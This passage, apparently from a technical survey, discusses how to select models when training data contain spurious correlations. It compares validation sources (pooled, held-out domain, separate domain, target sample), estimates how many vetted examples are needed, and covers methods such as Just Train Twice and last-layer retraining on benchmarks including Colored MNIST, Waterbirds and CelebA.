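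The rule also fails on the two easier test domains, where pooling succeeded. Suppose the training domains have 20% and 90% wrong colours:

1. With the 90% domain left out, the model trains only on the 20% domain, learns to use colour and scores 10% on the domain left out.
2. With the 20% domain left out, the model learns to read the colours backwards and scores 20% on the domain left out.
3. The setting's average is 15%. A setting so bad that the network learns nothing scores about 50% and beats it.

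With only two training domains, leaving one out removes the contrast that made training favour shape. This is presumably why the chosen ERM models scored 46.0% and 46.6%, close to guessing, although pooling found models above 72% among the same draws.

The method also takes a lot of compute. With three training domains and 20 settings, a developer has to train 60 models instead of 20 before training the final one.

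### A separate validation domain

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use a different rule, which they call OoD validation. They choose the model with the highest accuracy on a validation set that follows neither the training distribution nor the test distribution. They assume that models that do well on this set also do well on the test set. They preferred this rule to leaving out training domains because leaving out domains takes more computation and loses training data when there are only two domains, and because one of their datasets, Camelyon17, already came with such a validation set. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from five hospitals for detecting tumours.

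Ye and colleagues took validation data from a separate domain in their version of NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. In the training images, animals are mostly in forests or on grass and vehicles are mostly on snow or beaches. In one training domain, 2.4% of the images break this pattern, compared with 4.9% in the other and 90% in the test domain. The validation set contains 50 images of each class in each setting, so half of its 400 images break the pattern and the background does not help predict the class. The ERM models chosen with this set scored 72.1% on the test domain and the IRM models scored 73.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Ye and colleagues did not apply another selection rule to the same models, so it is unclear how much the balanced validation set contributed to these scores.

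Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. One of their tasks was to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital from records of their first 48 hours. They trained on patients from three regions of the United States, tested on a fourth, and used hospitals with no recorded region as the validation domain. To create a spurious feature of known strength, they gave the models a copy of the label with some values flipped. They flipped 90% of the values in the test region, 50% in the validation domain, and an average of 50% or less in the training regions.

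The table compares selection on pooled training data with selection on the separate domain. The score is the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.

| Data | ERM, pooled | ERM, separate domain | IRM, pooled | IRM, separate domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0%, 10% and 20% flipped in training | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.347 | 0.733 |
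| Intensive care, 20%, 30% and 40% flipped in training | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Intensive care, 40%, 50% and 60% flipped in training | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| Intensive care, no added feature | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.851 |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia, no added feature | 0.718 | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.693 |

With the strongest spurious feature, pooled selection produced models that did worse than guessing because they relied on a feature that was usually wrong in the test region. Selecting on the separate domain raised the ERM score from 0.305 to 0.678, but a model trained without the added feature scored 0.871. The search varied only the learning rate and method-specific settings, so the ten ERM candidates probably relied on the added feature to a similar degree. The result also varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.087.

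The benefit for ERM disappeared as the spurious feature became weaker, and there was no benefit on the unmodified data. This is unsurprising for the intensive-care records, because the ERM models did as well in the test region as models trained there, so there was hardly any shift to overcome. The failure on the X-rays is more serious, because a model trained on scans from the test hospital scored 0.841 compared with ERM's 0.718, and using a separate domain for validation did not help close that gap. The validation scans may have been no closer to the target than the training scans were, since both sets came from the United States and the test scans did not.

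In another experiment, a balanced validation set made little difference. Zhang and colleagues resampled the intensive-care patients so that death was much more common among men in the training regions, equally common among men and women in the validation domain, and more common among women in the test region. When the models did not receive gender as an input, choosing models on the validation domain raised the ERM score only from 0.766 to 0.778, well within the variation between repetitions.

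Zhang and colleagues describe their validation domain as having an intermediate level of spurious correlation, but that is not always enough. On Colored MNIST, a validation domain with 20% wrong colours would be intermediate, but colour would still predict the label better than shape, which overtakes it at 25%. The clinical and NICO validation domains had the further advantage that the spurious feature was completely uninformative.

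The validation data can also come from an entirely different dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a proposal by Krueger and colleagues to choose the hyperparameters that work best across all domains of an external dataset, but note that this is valid only if the two datasets are sufficiently related.

Whoever builds a separate validation set decides which shifts it represents. Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, argue that methods which train without group labels often rely on unrealistic assumptions about the validation set. They also find that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations present. A model may therefore still score well on a set balanced for the background by using, say, the lighting.

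### A sample of the target

The closest source to the target is a labelled sample of it, as in oracle selection. On the Colored MNIST domain where 90% of the colours are wrong, oracle selection raised IRM's accuracy from 10.1% to 65.2%. This domain accounts for almost all of the rise in IRM's average accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%. ERM reached only 30.0% on the same domain with oracle selection, evidently because ERM training, unlike IRM training, had not produced a candidate that mostly used shape.

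The choice of source also changes how algorithms compare. With pooled selection, all nine algorithms averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST, so a researcher would have concluded they were equally good. With a target sample, their averages ranged from 57.6% to 70.2%.

Here the developer assumes that the sample represents the conditions in which the model will be used and that those conditions will last. Scans from one hospital may not represent the twenty hospitals that will use the model, and a sample collected this year may not represent next year's patients.

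Even a perfectly representative validation sample can favour a model that relies on the wrong feature. In the intensive-care experiment, a model trained on records from the test region scored 0.963 with the added feature and 0.852 without it. The model had learned that the added feature was usually wrong there, so it used the feature in reverse. Zhang and colleagues expect such a model to transfer very poorly to other places. Validation on these records would still favour it, as with the reversed colours.

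Outside research benchmarks, developers can often collect target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the easiest way to build a classifier for cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

### Why the source matters on some datasets and not on others

Colored MNIST is unusual among the DomainBed datasets. The table below gives ERM's average test accuracy (%) on each dataset and, for five of them, two measures of shift that Ye and colleagues estimated.

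| Dataset | Pooled | Held out in turn | Target sample | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 | | |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 | | |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
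| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | | |

The averages differ by about five points, but much of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. Without it, they would be 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. These figures are from the first version of the DomainBed paper. Ye and colleagues describe the published version as comparing fourteen algorithms on seven datasets and reaching the same main conclusion, that ERM beats most of the specialised methods.

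To explain why datasets behave so differently, Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift in the features that do not determine the label. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the probabilities of a feature value $z$ in the training and test data. Diversity shift comes from the set $S$ of values that occur in only one of the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z) - q(z)|\, dz.$$

Correlation shift comes from the set $T$ of values that occur in both but have a different relation to the label $y$:

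$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\, \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\, dz.$$

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. On Colored MNIST, red and green occur equally often in training and testing, so the diversity shift is 0. In the pooled training domains, 85% of red digits have label 1, compared with 10% in the test domain. The difference is 0.75 for each of the two labels, which adds up to 1.5 for red and likewise for green. Halving this gives a correlation shift of 0.75 for colour. Ye and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 is lower, but they obtained it from features that a neural network had learned to tell the domains apart.

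The sketches in PACS contain lines and textures that are absent from photographs, but they show the same classes of object. A model that recognises dogs better in photographs, cartoons and paintings will usually recognise them better in sketches too, so the candidates tend to rank in a similar order on different validation sets. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, the feature that helps most in the training domains is harmful in the test domain, so the ranking depends on whether the validation data come from the training domains or the test domain.

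Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places, fits this explanation less well. Its estimated correlation shift is zero, yet selecting with a target sample improved all nine algorithms by 3.0 to 6.3 points over pooled selection. Candidates that score equally well at the old locations may perform differently at new ones.

The two measures are also of limited use for choosing a source in advance. Ye and colleagues' procedure trains a network on labelled examples from both distributions, so a developer needs labelled target data to use it. The estimates can be noisy. For Camelyon17, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 with a standard error of 0.80, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

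### Whether in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

Developers could validate on data from the pooled training domains alone if models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that this nearly always holds. They found an almost linear relation between the two accuracies across many models, after a rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. They suggested that developers might therefore be able to focus on a single metric. Mania and Sra attributed the pattern to the mild distribution shifts in common benchmarks.

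A later study by Wenzel and colleagues found the relation on only some datasets. On others, models with the same in-distribution accuracy varied widely out of distribution, or every model did badly there. But the study found no dataset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse out of distribution.

Teney, Lin and colleagues argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such cases also occur in practice. Their main experiment used Camelyon17 and ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds. They retrained the last layer of each network with ten further seeds, for each training length from 1 to 10 epochs, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained 24,000 models with the diversity penalty from Teney's earlier work on image collages.

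For nearly all of the ten networks, ordinary models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy on the test hospital. This trend was hard to see because their in-distribution accuracy varied so little. The models trained with the diversity penalty covered a wider range, which made the trend obvious. Their OOD accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy to a peak, then fell.

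Teney and colleagues found inverse relations on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and a text task in which a small language model sorts research paper abstracts into 172 categories. The test abstracts in that task come from a different period. Teney and colleagues also point to earlier results on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three benchmarks for it with severe shifts showed an inverse relation, while question-answering data with milder shifts showed a positive one.

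The positive and inverse findings are compatible, as a simplified model of Colored MNIST shows. Suppose a candidate follows colour on a share $r$ of the images and judges the rest by shape, with accuracy $a$. Its accuracies on the pooled training domains and on the test domain with 90% wrong colours are

$$A_{\mathrm{in}} = (1-r)\,a + 0.85\,r, \qquad A_{\mathrm{out}} = (1-r)\,a + 0.10\,r.$$

If candidates differ mainly in $a$, how well they recognize shapes, in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rise together. If they differ mainly in $r$, how much they rely on colour, the two accuracies move in opposite directions. With $a = 0.75$, each point gained in in-distribution accuracy then comes with a loss of 6.5 points in OOD accuracy. An earlier version of the Camelyon17 paper, by Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), contains a similar result for linear regression, where adding a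 spurious feature always lowers the in-distribution loss, and also raises the OOD loss if the feature is unstable enough.

The same formula shows how selection can hide an inverse relation. Suppose a researcher keeps only the candidates that score at least 84% in distribution. All of them follow colour on at least 90% of the images, so none scores above 16.5% in the test domain. The researcher discards the shape model, which would have scored 75% there, without measuring its OOD accuracy. The remaining candidates have almost the same in-distribution accuracy, so a relation in either direction would be hard to detect among them.

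Teney and colleagues reproduced this effect with their own data. When they plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band like those Wenzel and colleagues had reported. They make the same criticism of a benchmark that reported no correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy after tuning every method for in-distribution accuracy and obtaining 98% to 99% each time.

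This is good evidence that inverse relations occur on real data, but it does not show that they are common, and Teney and colleagues say their frequency is difficult to estimate. The small differences between selection rules on most DomainBed datasets suggest that pooled selection is often adequate. But DomainBed could easily have missed the Camelyon17 pattern, because its target-sample rule scored models only at the end of training, and much of that pattern appears between epochs. A low estimate of correlation shift does not rule out an inverse relation either, since Ye and colleagues' estimate for Camelyon17 was zero.

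### Which source to use

A developer can go through these cases in order and use the first one that applies.

1. Labelled target examples are available. Validate on them, and include several sites or periods if the model will be used in more than one. If a known shortcut is likely to be reversed in the target, also score the candidates on examples where it is uninformative.
2. There are no target examples, but the developer knows which feature is suspect. Collect or construct a separate set in which that feature says nothing about the label. A domain with a slightly weaker bias may leave the ranking unchanged.
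3. The suspect feature is unknown, but there are several training domains that plausibly differ from one another as the target will differ from them. Hold out each one in turn, and distrust the result if the winning setting scores close to chance.
4. The training domains are few or probably share the same biases. Pooled validation is then the fallback, and it is reasonable if the target is likely to differ only in appearance. Keep the models from earlier epochs and the candidates with slightly lower accuracy, because one of them may turn out to be the best when shifted examples become available.

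## How many vetted examples are needed, and what they cost

The number of vetted examples a developer needs depends on how different the candidate models are. Twenty are plenty for rejecting a model that uses colour in favour of one that uses shape, but several hundred may be too few to tell which of two settings of the same debiasing method is better.

### Comparing two models

If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy on $n$ randomly drawn examples has a standard error of

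$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4 percentage points with 100 examples, 2 with 400 and 1 with 1,600. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

Model selection is easier than this suggests, because it only requires the difference between two models scored on the same examples. Any example that both models get right, or both get wrong, leaves the difference unchanged. Let $u$ be the share of examples that only model A gets right and $v$ the share that only model B gets right. A's true lead is $u - v$, and the measured lead has a standard error of

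$$\sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u - v)^2}{n}}.$$

In the Colored MNIST test domain, where 90% of the colours are wrong, the shape model scores 75% and the colour model 10%. Their errors are independent, because one random draw flips the label and a separate one picks the colour. The shape model alone is right on 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% of examples, and the colour model alone on 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5%. With 20 examples, the standard error of the difference is 11.8 points, so the expected lead of 65 points is about 5.5 standard errors, and the chance that the colour model scores at least as high is below 1 in 100,000. With five examples, the shape model still scores higher about 98% of the time.

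Now suppose that A scores 82% and B scores 80%, and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples. Then $u$ is 6% and $v$ is 4%. To pick A in 95% of samples, the true lead has to be 1.645 standard errors, so

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times (0.10 - 0.02^2)}{0.02^2} \approx 670.$$

Only about 67 of these examples affect the choice. A gets roughly 40 of them right, and the alternative gets roughly 27. With 100 examples, the developer would pick A only about three times in four. That may be acceptable, since the wrong choice lowers accuracy by just two points.

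The number of examples needed depends heavily on how much the two models' errors overlap. If their errors were independent, exactly one model would be right on about 31% of examples, and the developer would need about 2,080 examples. A developer with plenty of unlabelled images can also label fewer images by running both models on 670 of them and labelling only those on which the models disagree, which is about 67 images in a two-class task. DivDis chooses which images to label in the same way. Images chosen this way aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate either model's overall accuracy.

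### Choosing among many candidates

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for any number of candidates. For one model, the probability that the measured accuracy misses the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The union bound adds up these probabilities over all $k$ candidates. Setting the total to $\delta$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

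With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every score is then within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. At worst, the selected model's score is $\varepsilon$ too high and the best model's score is $\varepsilon$ too low, so the selected model is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best.

For 20 candidates, 100 examples and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 18.3 points, so the selected model is within about 37 points of the best. This guarantee is nearly useless, since it would allow choosing a model with 53% accuracy over one with 90%. Guaranteeing a gap of at most two points this way would take about 33,000 examples.

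The bound is loose because it treats every score as being as noisy as that of a model with 50% accuracy, and because it ignores the overlap between the models' errors. Suppose that each of the other candidates differs from the best model in correctness on 10% of examples. With 100 examples and 95% confidence, as before, a normal approximation to the paired differences then puts the selected model within about 9 points of the best. The bound correctly shows that the number of candidates matters much less than one might expect, since going from 20 candidates to 200 only widens it from 37 points to 42. But it only limits how much worse the selected model can be than the best one, and the selected model's validation score is still too high on average.

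### Why worst-group accuracy takes more examples

An estimate of worst-group accuracy can be no more precise than the accuracy estimate for the worst group, which is often the smallest. The group sizes below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The last column gives the standard error of the validation accuracy estimate for each group, assuming the model is 80% accurate on that group.

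| Dataset and group | Training | Validation | Test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 | 1.9 points |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 | 1.9 points |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 3.5 points |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 3.5 points |
| CelebA: woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 | 0.4 points |
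| CelebA: man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 | 0.4 points |
| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 | 0.7 points |
| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | 3.0 points |

CelebA's validation set is more than 16 times as large as that of Waterbirds (19,867 images versus 1,199), but it measures worst-group accuracy hardly any better, because only 0.9% of its images show blond men. A developer who labelled portraits at random would need to label about 11,000 to find 100 blond men. Searching for them directly would take far less work. Building the Waterbirds validation set was easier still, because its images are composites and half of each class could be placed on each background.

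The CelebA test set contains only 180 images of blond men, so published results have the same problem. Repeating a training run doesn't help, because every run is scored on the same 180 images. A difference of one or two points on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, even when the spread over repeated runs is small.

Taking the minimum over several groups also introduces a bias. Suppose model A's true accuracy is 80% on all four groups, while model B's is 78% on one group and 95% on the rest. With 100 examples per group, A's lowest measured score is about 76% on average, because at least one of its four groups will usually score below 80% by chance. B's is about 78%. Validation would favour B more often than not, although A's true worst-group accuracy is higher.

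The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested several debiasing methods with very small groups, to imitate medical projects where data are scarce. Most of its validation sets had 200 images, with only two in each minority group. The study selected models by their average accuracy over the four groups, so a single minority image could change the score by 12.5 points. A model that classifies minority images at random has a 6% chance of getting all four right. With 20 such models, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 72%. The study concludes that scarce minority examples make model selection and hyperparameter tuning unreliable.

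### Just Train Twice with smaller and smaller validation sets

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured how far the validation set can shrink in practice. In the first of the method's two stages, an ERM model trains for $T$ epochs, and the training examples it gets wrong form the error set $E$. In the second stage, a new model minimises a loss in which these examples have weight $\lambda$:

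$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f(x), y).$$

The first stage has to be short because a network trained for too long can memorise every example, leaving $E$ empty. With $\lambda = 1$, the second stage is ordinary ERM.

The method works because a model that relies on the background mostly gets the conflicting examples wrong. On Waterbirds, the error set $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of $E$, compared with 1.2% of the training data, which implies that $E$ had about 257 images, 49 of them waterbirds on land. With the selected weight of 100, the group's share of the second model's training data rises to about 16%. Which images represent each group in $E$ hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in $E$ with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%.

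The search selected $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$ on Waterbirds, but $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 50$ on CelebA. A developer therefore can't simply copy settings from a published result, and the score used to choose them matters a great deal. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for three methods that train without group labels, each tuned in two ways. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss. Learning from Failure, described earlier, first trains a deliberately biased network.

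| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuning for average accuracy typically selected a weaker penalty on large weights and more training epochs. Plain ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, better than any of the three debiasing methods tuned for average accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still used group labels to select the final model for every method in its comparison.

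Liu and colleagues then tuned Just Train Twice on 20%, 10% and 5% of each validation set. The image counts below are calculated from the full group sizes.

| Dataset | Validation images | Images in the smallest group | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 133 | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | about 240 | about 27 | 84.0% |
| Waterbirds | about 120 | about 13 | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | about 60 | about 7 | 76.0% |
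| CelebA | 19,867 | 182 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | about 3,970 | about 36 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | about 1,990 | about 18 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | about 990 | about 9 | 82.2% |

The only large drop is on Waterbirds with about 60 images, although the paper's caption places it on CelebA. Nine blond men were enough on CelebA because the bad settings there were much worse than the good ones, even though an accuracy of 80% measured on nine examples has a standard error of 13 points. For example, if one model has 81.1% accuracy on blond men and another has 40.6%, the expected gap on nine examples is 1.9 standard errors even if their errors are independent. That is enough to pick the better model about 97% of the time. The search probably kept selecting the same setting, since the results are identical at three sizes.

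These results don't show that nine examples per group are enough in general. On Waterbirds, 120 images gave a better result than 240, so chance affected the results. A finer search, in which many settings perform almost as well as the best one, would also need more examples to identify the best, though choosing the wrong setting would matter less.

### Labelling and checking

Group labels cost more than ordinary labels because the annotator has to judge both the class and the suspect feature. In CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic, the suspect feature is any mention of a demographic group, so annotators have to record mentions of eight identities in each comment. LaBonte and colleagues add that privacy and fairness concerns can make groups hard to annotate. Somebody also has to identify the suspect feature before anyone can label it, which takes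 as much work for a small set as for a large one.

Liu and colleagues point out that the standard validation sets are already two to ten times smaller than the training sets. Recent methods use far fewer group labels:

- *SpurCon* (2026) starts from 10 hand-labelled images per group on Waterbirds and two medical datasets, and uses them to estimate the spurious feature for all the remaining training and validation images. Labelling more images changed performance only marginally.
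- *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 group-labelled reference examples, a tenth of its usual 599. These examples determine the weights of the training data, so the result does not show that 60 are enough for choosing the model as well.
- LaBonte and colleagues report that their own method holds up with 1% of the group labels normally used for model selection. Its candidates presumably differ little, so that a poor choice among them costs little.

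Checking the labels takes time too, but skipping it increases the number of examples needed. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a two-class validation set are wrong at random. Each wrong label on an image where the two models disagree credits the wrong model. This multiplies the expected lead by 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.8. For the models with 82% and 80% accuracy, the lead falls from 2 points to 1.6, and the number of examples needed rises from about 670 to about 1,050. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it takes less time than labelling another 380 examples.

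If hurried annotators label birds by the background, even a large validation set will favour models that do the same. Mistakes in the group labels seem less harmful, at least for some methods. *SpurCon* still beat its baseline when 20% of the experts' labels for the spurious feature were wrong.

### Computing

Scoring a finished model on a few hundred images takes almost no time, but each candidate requires its own training run. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues' search trains nine second-stage models for each value of $\lambda$, combining three values of $T$ with three pairs of learning rate and penalty strength. Each model trains for up to 300 epochs.

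*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that one run of group DRO on a single Titan XP, a graphics card from 2017, took 2.3 hours on Waterbirds and 12 hours on CelebA. At that speed, 20 candidates would take about two days on Waterbirds and ten days on CelebA. With large networks, the developer may run out of computing time before running out of vetted examples.

### Training on the examples instead

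A developer who uses the vetted examples only to score models gives up the chance to train on them. Last-layer retraining and Spread Spurious Attribute show how much that training can help.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version of last-layer retraining Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train a network on the biased data with ordinary ERM.
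2. Discard its last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a prediction.
3. Run the vetted images through the remaining layers and store the resulting features, 2,048 numbers per image in their image experiments.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, using equal numbers of examples from every group. Repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

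The method works when the network has learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds without any conflicting examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds but gave more weight to the background.

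Retraining can therefore produce a model that selection could not have found among the ERM candidates. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this on a five-class version of coloured MNIST in which colour predicted the class perfectly during training. ERM scored 0% on the worst group, and retraining the last layer of the same kind of network raised this to 77.3%. On MNIST-CIFAR, however, where the digit predicted the class perfectly, the features did not contain enough information about the photograph for retraining to classify it with high accuracy.

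Spread Spurious Attribute uses the group labels to guess the missing ones:

1. Train a network to predict the spurious feature, such as the background, using half of the group-labelled examples. The other half serves to tune this network.
2. Let the network also learn from its own confident predictions on the training images. The confidence threshold differs between groups, so that each group contributes about the same number of images.
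3. Use its predictions to assign every training image to a group, then run group DRO on the result. The group-labelled examples now serve to choose the hyperparameters.

To avoid reinforcing a network's own labeling errors, Nam and colleagues split the training images into three parts and label each part with a network trained on the other two.

The next table compares worst-group test accuracy when each method has the full validation set. In the MultiNLI dataset, the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is whether negation words are present.

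| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Choosing | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Choosing and training | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Choosing and training | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Choosing and training, with labels for the whole training set too | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

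Using the labels for training as well as selection adds two to nine points on the first three datasets and less than one on CivilComments. Both methods come close to group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. The figures come from research teams whose training procedures differ in details such as data augmentation, so small differences in the table are not reliable.

The advantage of training on the labels persists when there are few of them. With about 60 labelled images on Waterbirds, Spread Spurious Attribute scored 87.1%, compared with 76.0% for Just Train Twice. With about 990 on CelebA, the figures were 86.7% and 82.2%. The half of the CelebA labels used to train the predictor included only four blond men. The predictor got the gender of blond men right 75.7% of the time, which was still accurate enough for group DRO to work well.

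Last-layer retraining also takes much less compute to tune. Its only hyperparameter is the strength of a penalty that drives unhelpful weights to zero, and Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values, each requiring only a logistic regression on stored features. The choice of base network matters less too. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of one network trained with poor settings from 24.1% to 88.0%. Spread Spurious Attribute takes more compute than plain group DRO because it first trains three networks to predict the spurious feature, which added 9 hours on Waterbirds and 6 on CelebA on the Titan XP.

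The number of examples limits how much of the network a developer can retrain. A balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set has about 500 images. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on this balanced data, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer. They also fine-tuned all of an ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced data, without using the Waterbirds training set. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.3%, higher than Just Train Twice had achieved with the 4,795 training images and a validation set for model selection.

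Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that developers with group-labelled data should use them to find a better model, not only to tune hyperparameters. This is convincing when the smallest group has dozens of examples and the developer trusts the set to represent the target. Some examples must still be held out for choosing hyperparameters. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the last layer on half of the validation set, choose the penalty with the other half, then refit on the whole set. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also used half of the validation set to correct its model, and found on Waterbirds that a larger and more varied share improved group robustness further.

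Using vetted examples only to choose among models, rather than to retrain one, is safer in two situations. The first is when the smallest group has only two or three examples, because a balanced training set can then include only two or three from every other group, and these may not be typical. The second is when the vetted set has its own bias. For example, a last layer retrained on unbalanced images from the Colored MNIST test domain would learn that domain's reversed correlation between colour and label, whereas selection could return such a model only if the candidates already included one.

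## Selecting when no labelled out-of-distribution data exist

A developer may have to choose a model before seeing any labelled examples from the target, or may not know which feature to suspect. The default is then to select the model with the highest average accuracy on ordinary validation data. Researchers have measured how much performance this loses and proposed alternatives that use the biased data or unlabelled images from the target.

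### The price of selecting by average accuracy

According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, selecting by average accuracy on a biased validation set tends to reject the better model, partly because candidates that fully exploit the spurious feature score highest, as in Colored MNIST. These candidates include any setting at which a debiasing method behaves like ERM.

The other reason involves early stopping, which ends training when validation accuracy stops improving. When the researchers trained a network on Waterbirds, there was a stage when its accuracy on conflicting validation examples kept rising while its accuracy on the other examples fell for many epochs before recovering. Suppose 5% of the validation examples are conflicting, and accuracy rises by 15 points on these and falls by 1 point on the rest. Average accuracy then changes by 0.05 × 15 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.2 points, so early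 stopping would keep the earlier, more biased model.

To measure the damage, they define a method's price of unawareness. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of hyperparameter settings tried, $\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)$ the worst-group test accuracy with setting $\gamma$, and $\gamma_{\mathrm{acc}}$ the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. The price is

$$\mathrm{PoU} = \frac{\max_{\gamma \in \Gamma} \mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma_{\mathrm{acc}})}.$$

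A ratio of 1 means that selecting by average accuracy found the best candidate, and a ratio of 2 means that the best candidate had twice the worst-group accuracy of the selected one. The numerator comes from the test set, so the ratio somewhat overstates the gain from using a group-labelled validation set.

The table shows the measured drops in performance. Even-Odd and cMNIST use coloured digits, and BAR contains photographs of actions that usually occur in a particular setting. BAR has no group labels, so its figures are for the worst class instead of the worst group. MaskTune fine-tunes an ERM model on images after masking the regions the model relied on.

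| Method | Even-Odd | cMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Learning from Failure | 5.26 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Just Train Twice | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| MaskTune | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.53 | 1.07 | 2.39 |

A method can lose little accuracy in selection and still perform poorly. For ERM on Waterbirds, the ratio of the best candidate's worst-group accuracy to the selected candidate's is close to 1 because all the candidates are poor, and the selected one reaches only 44.9%. Just Train Twice did no better, at 44.5%, although its ratio implies that the search included a candidate with about 60%.

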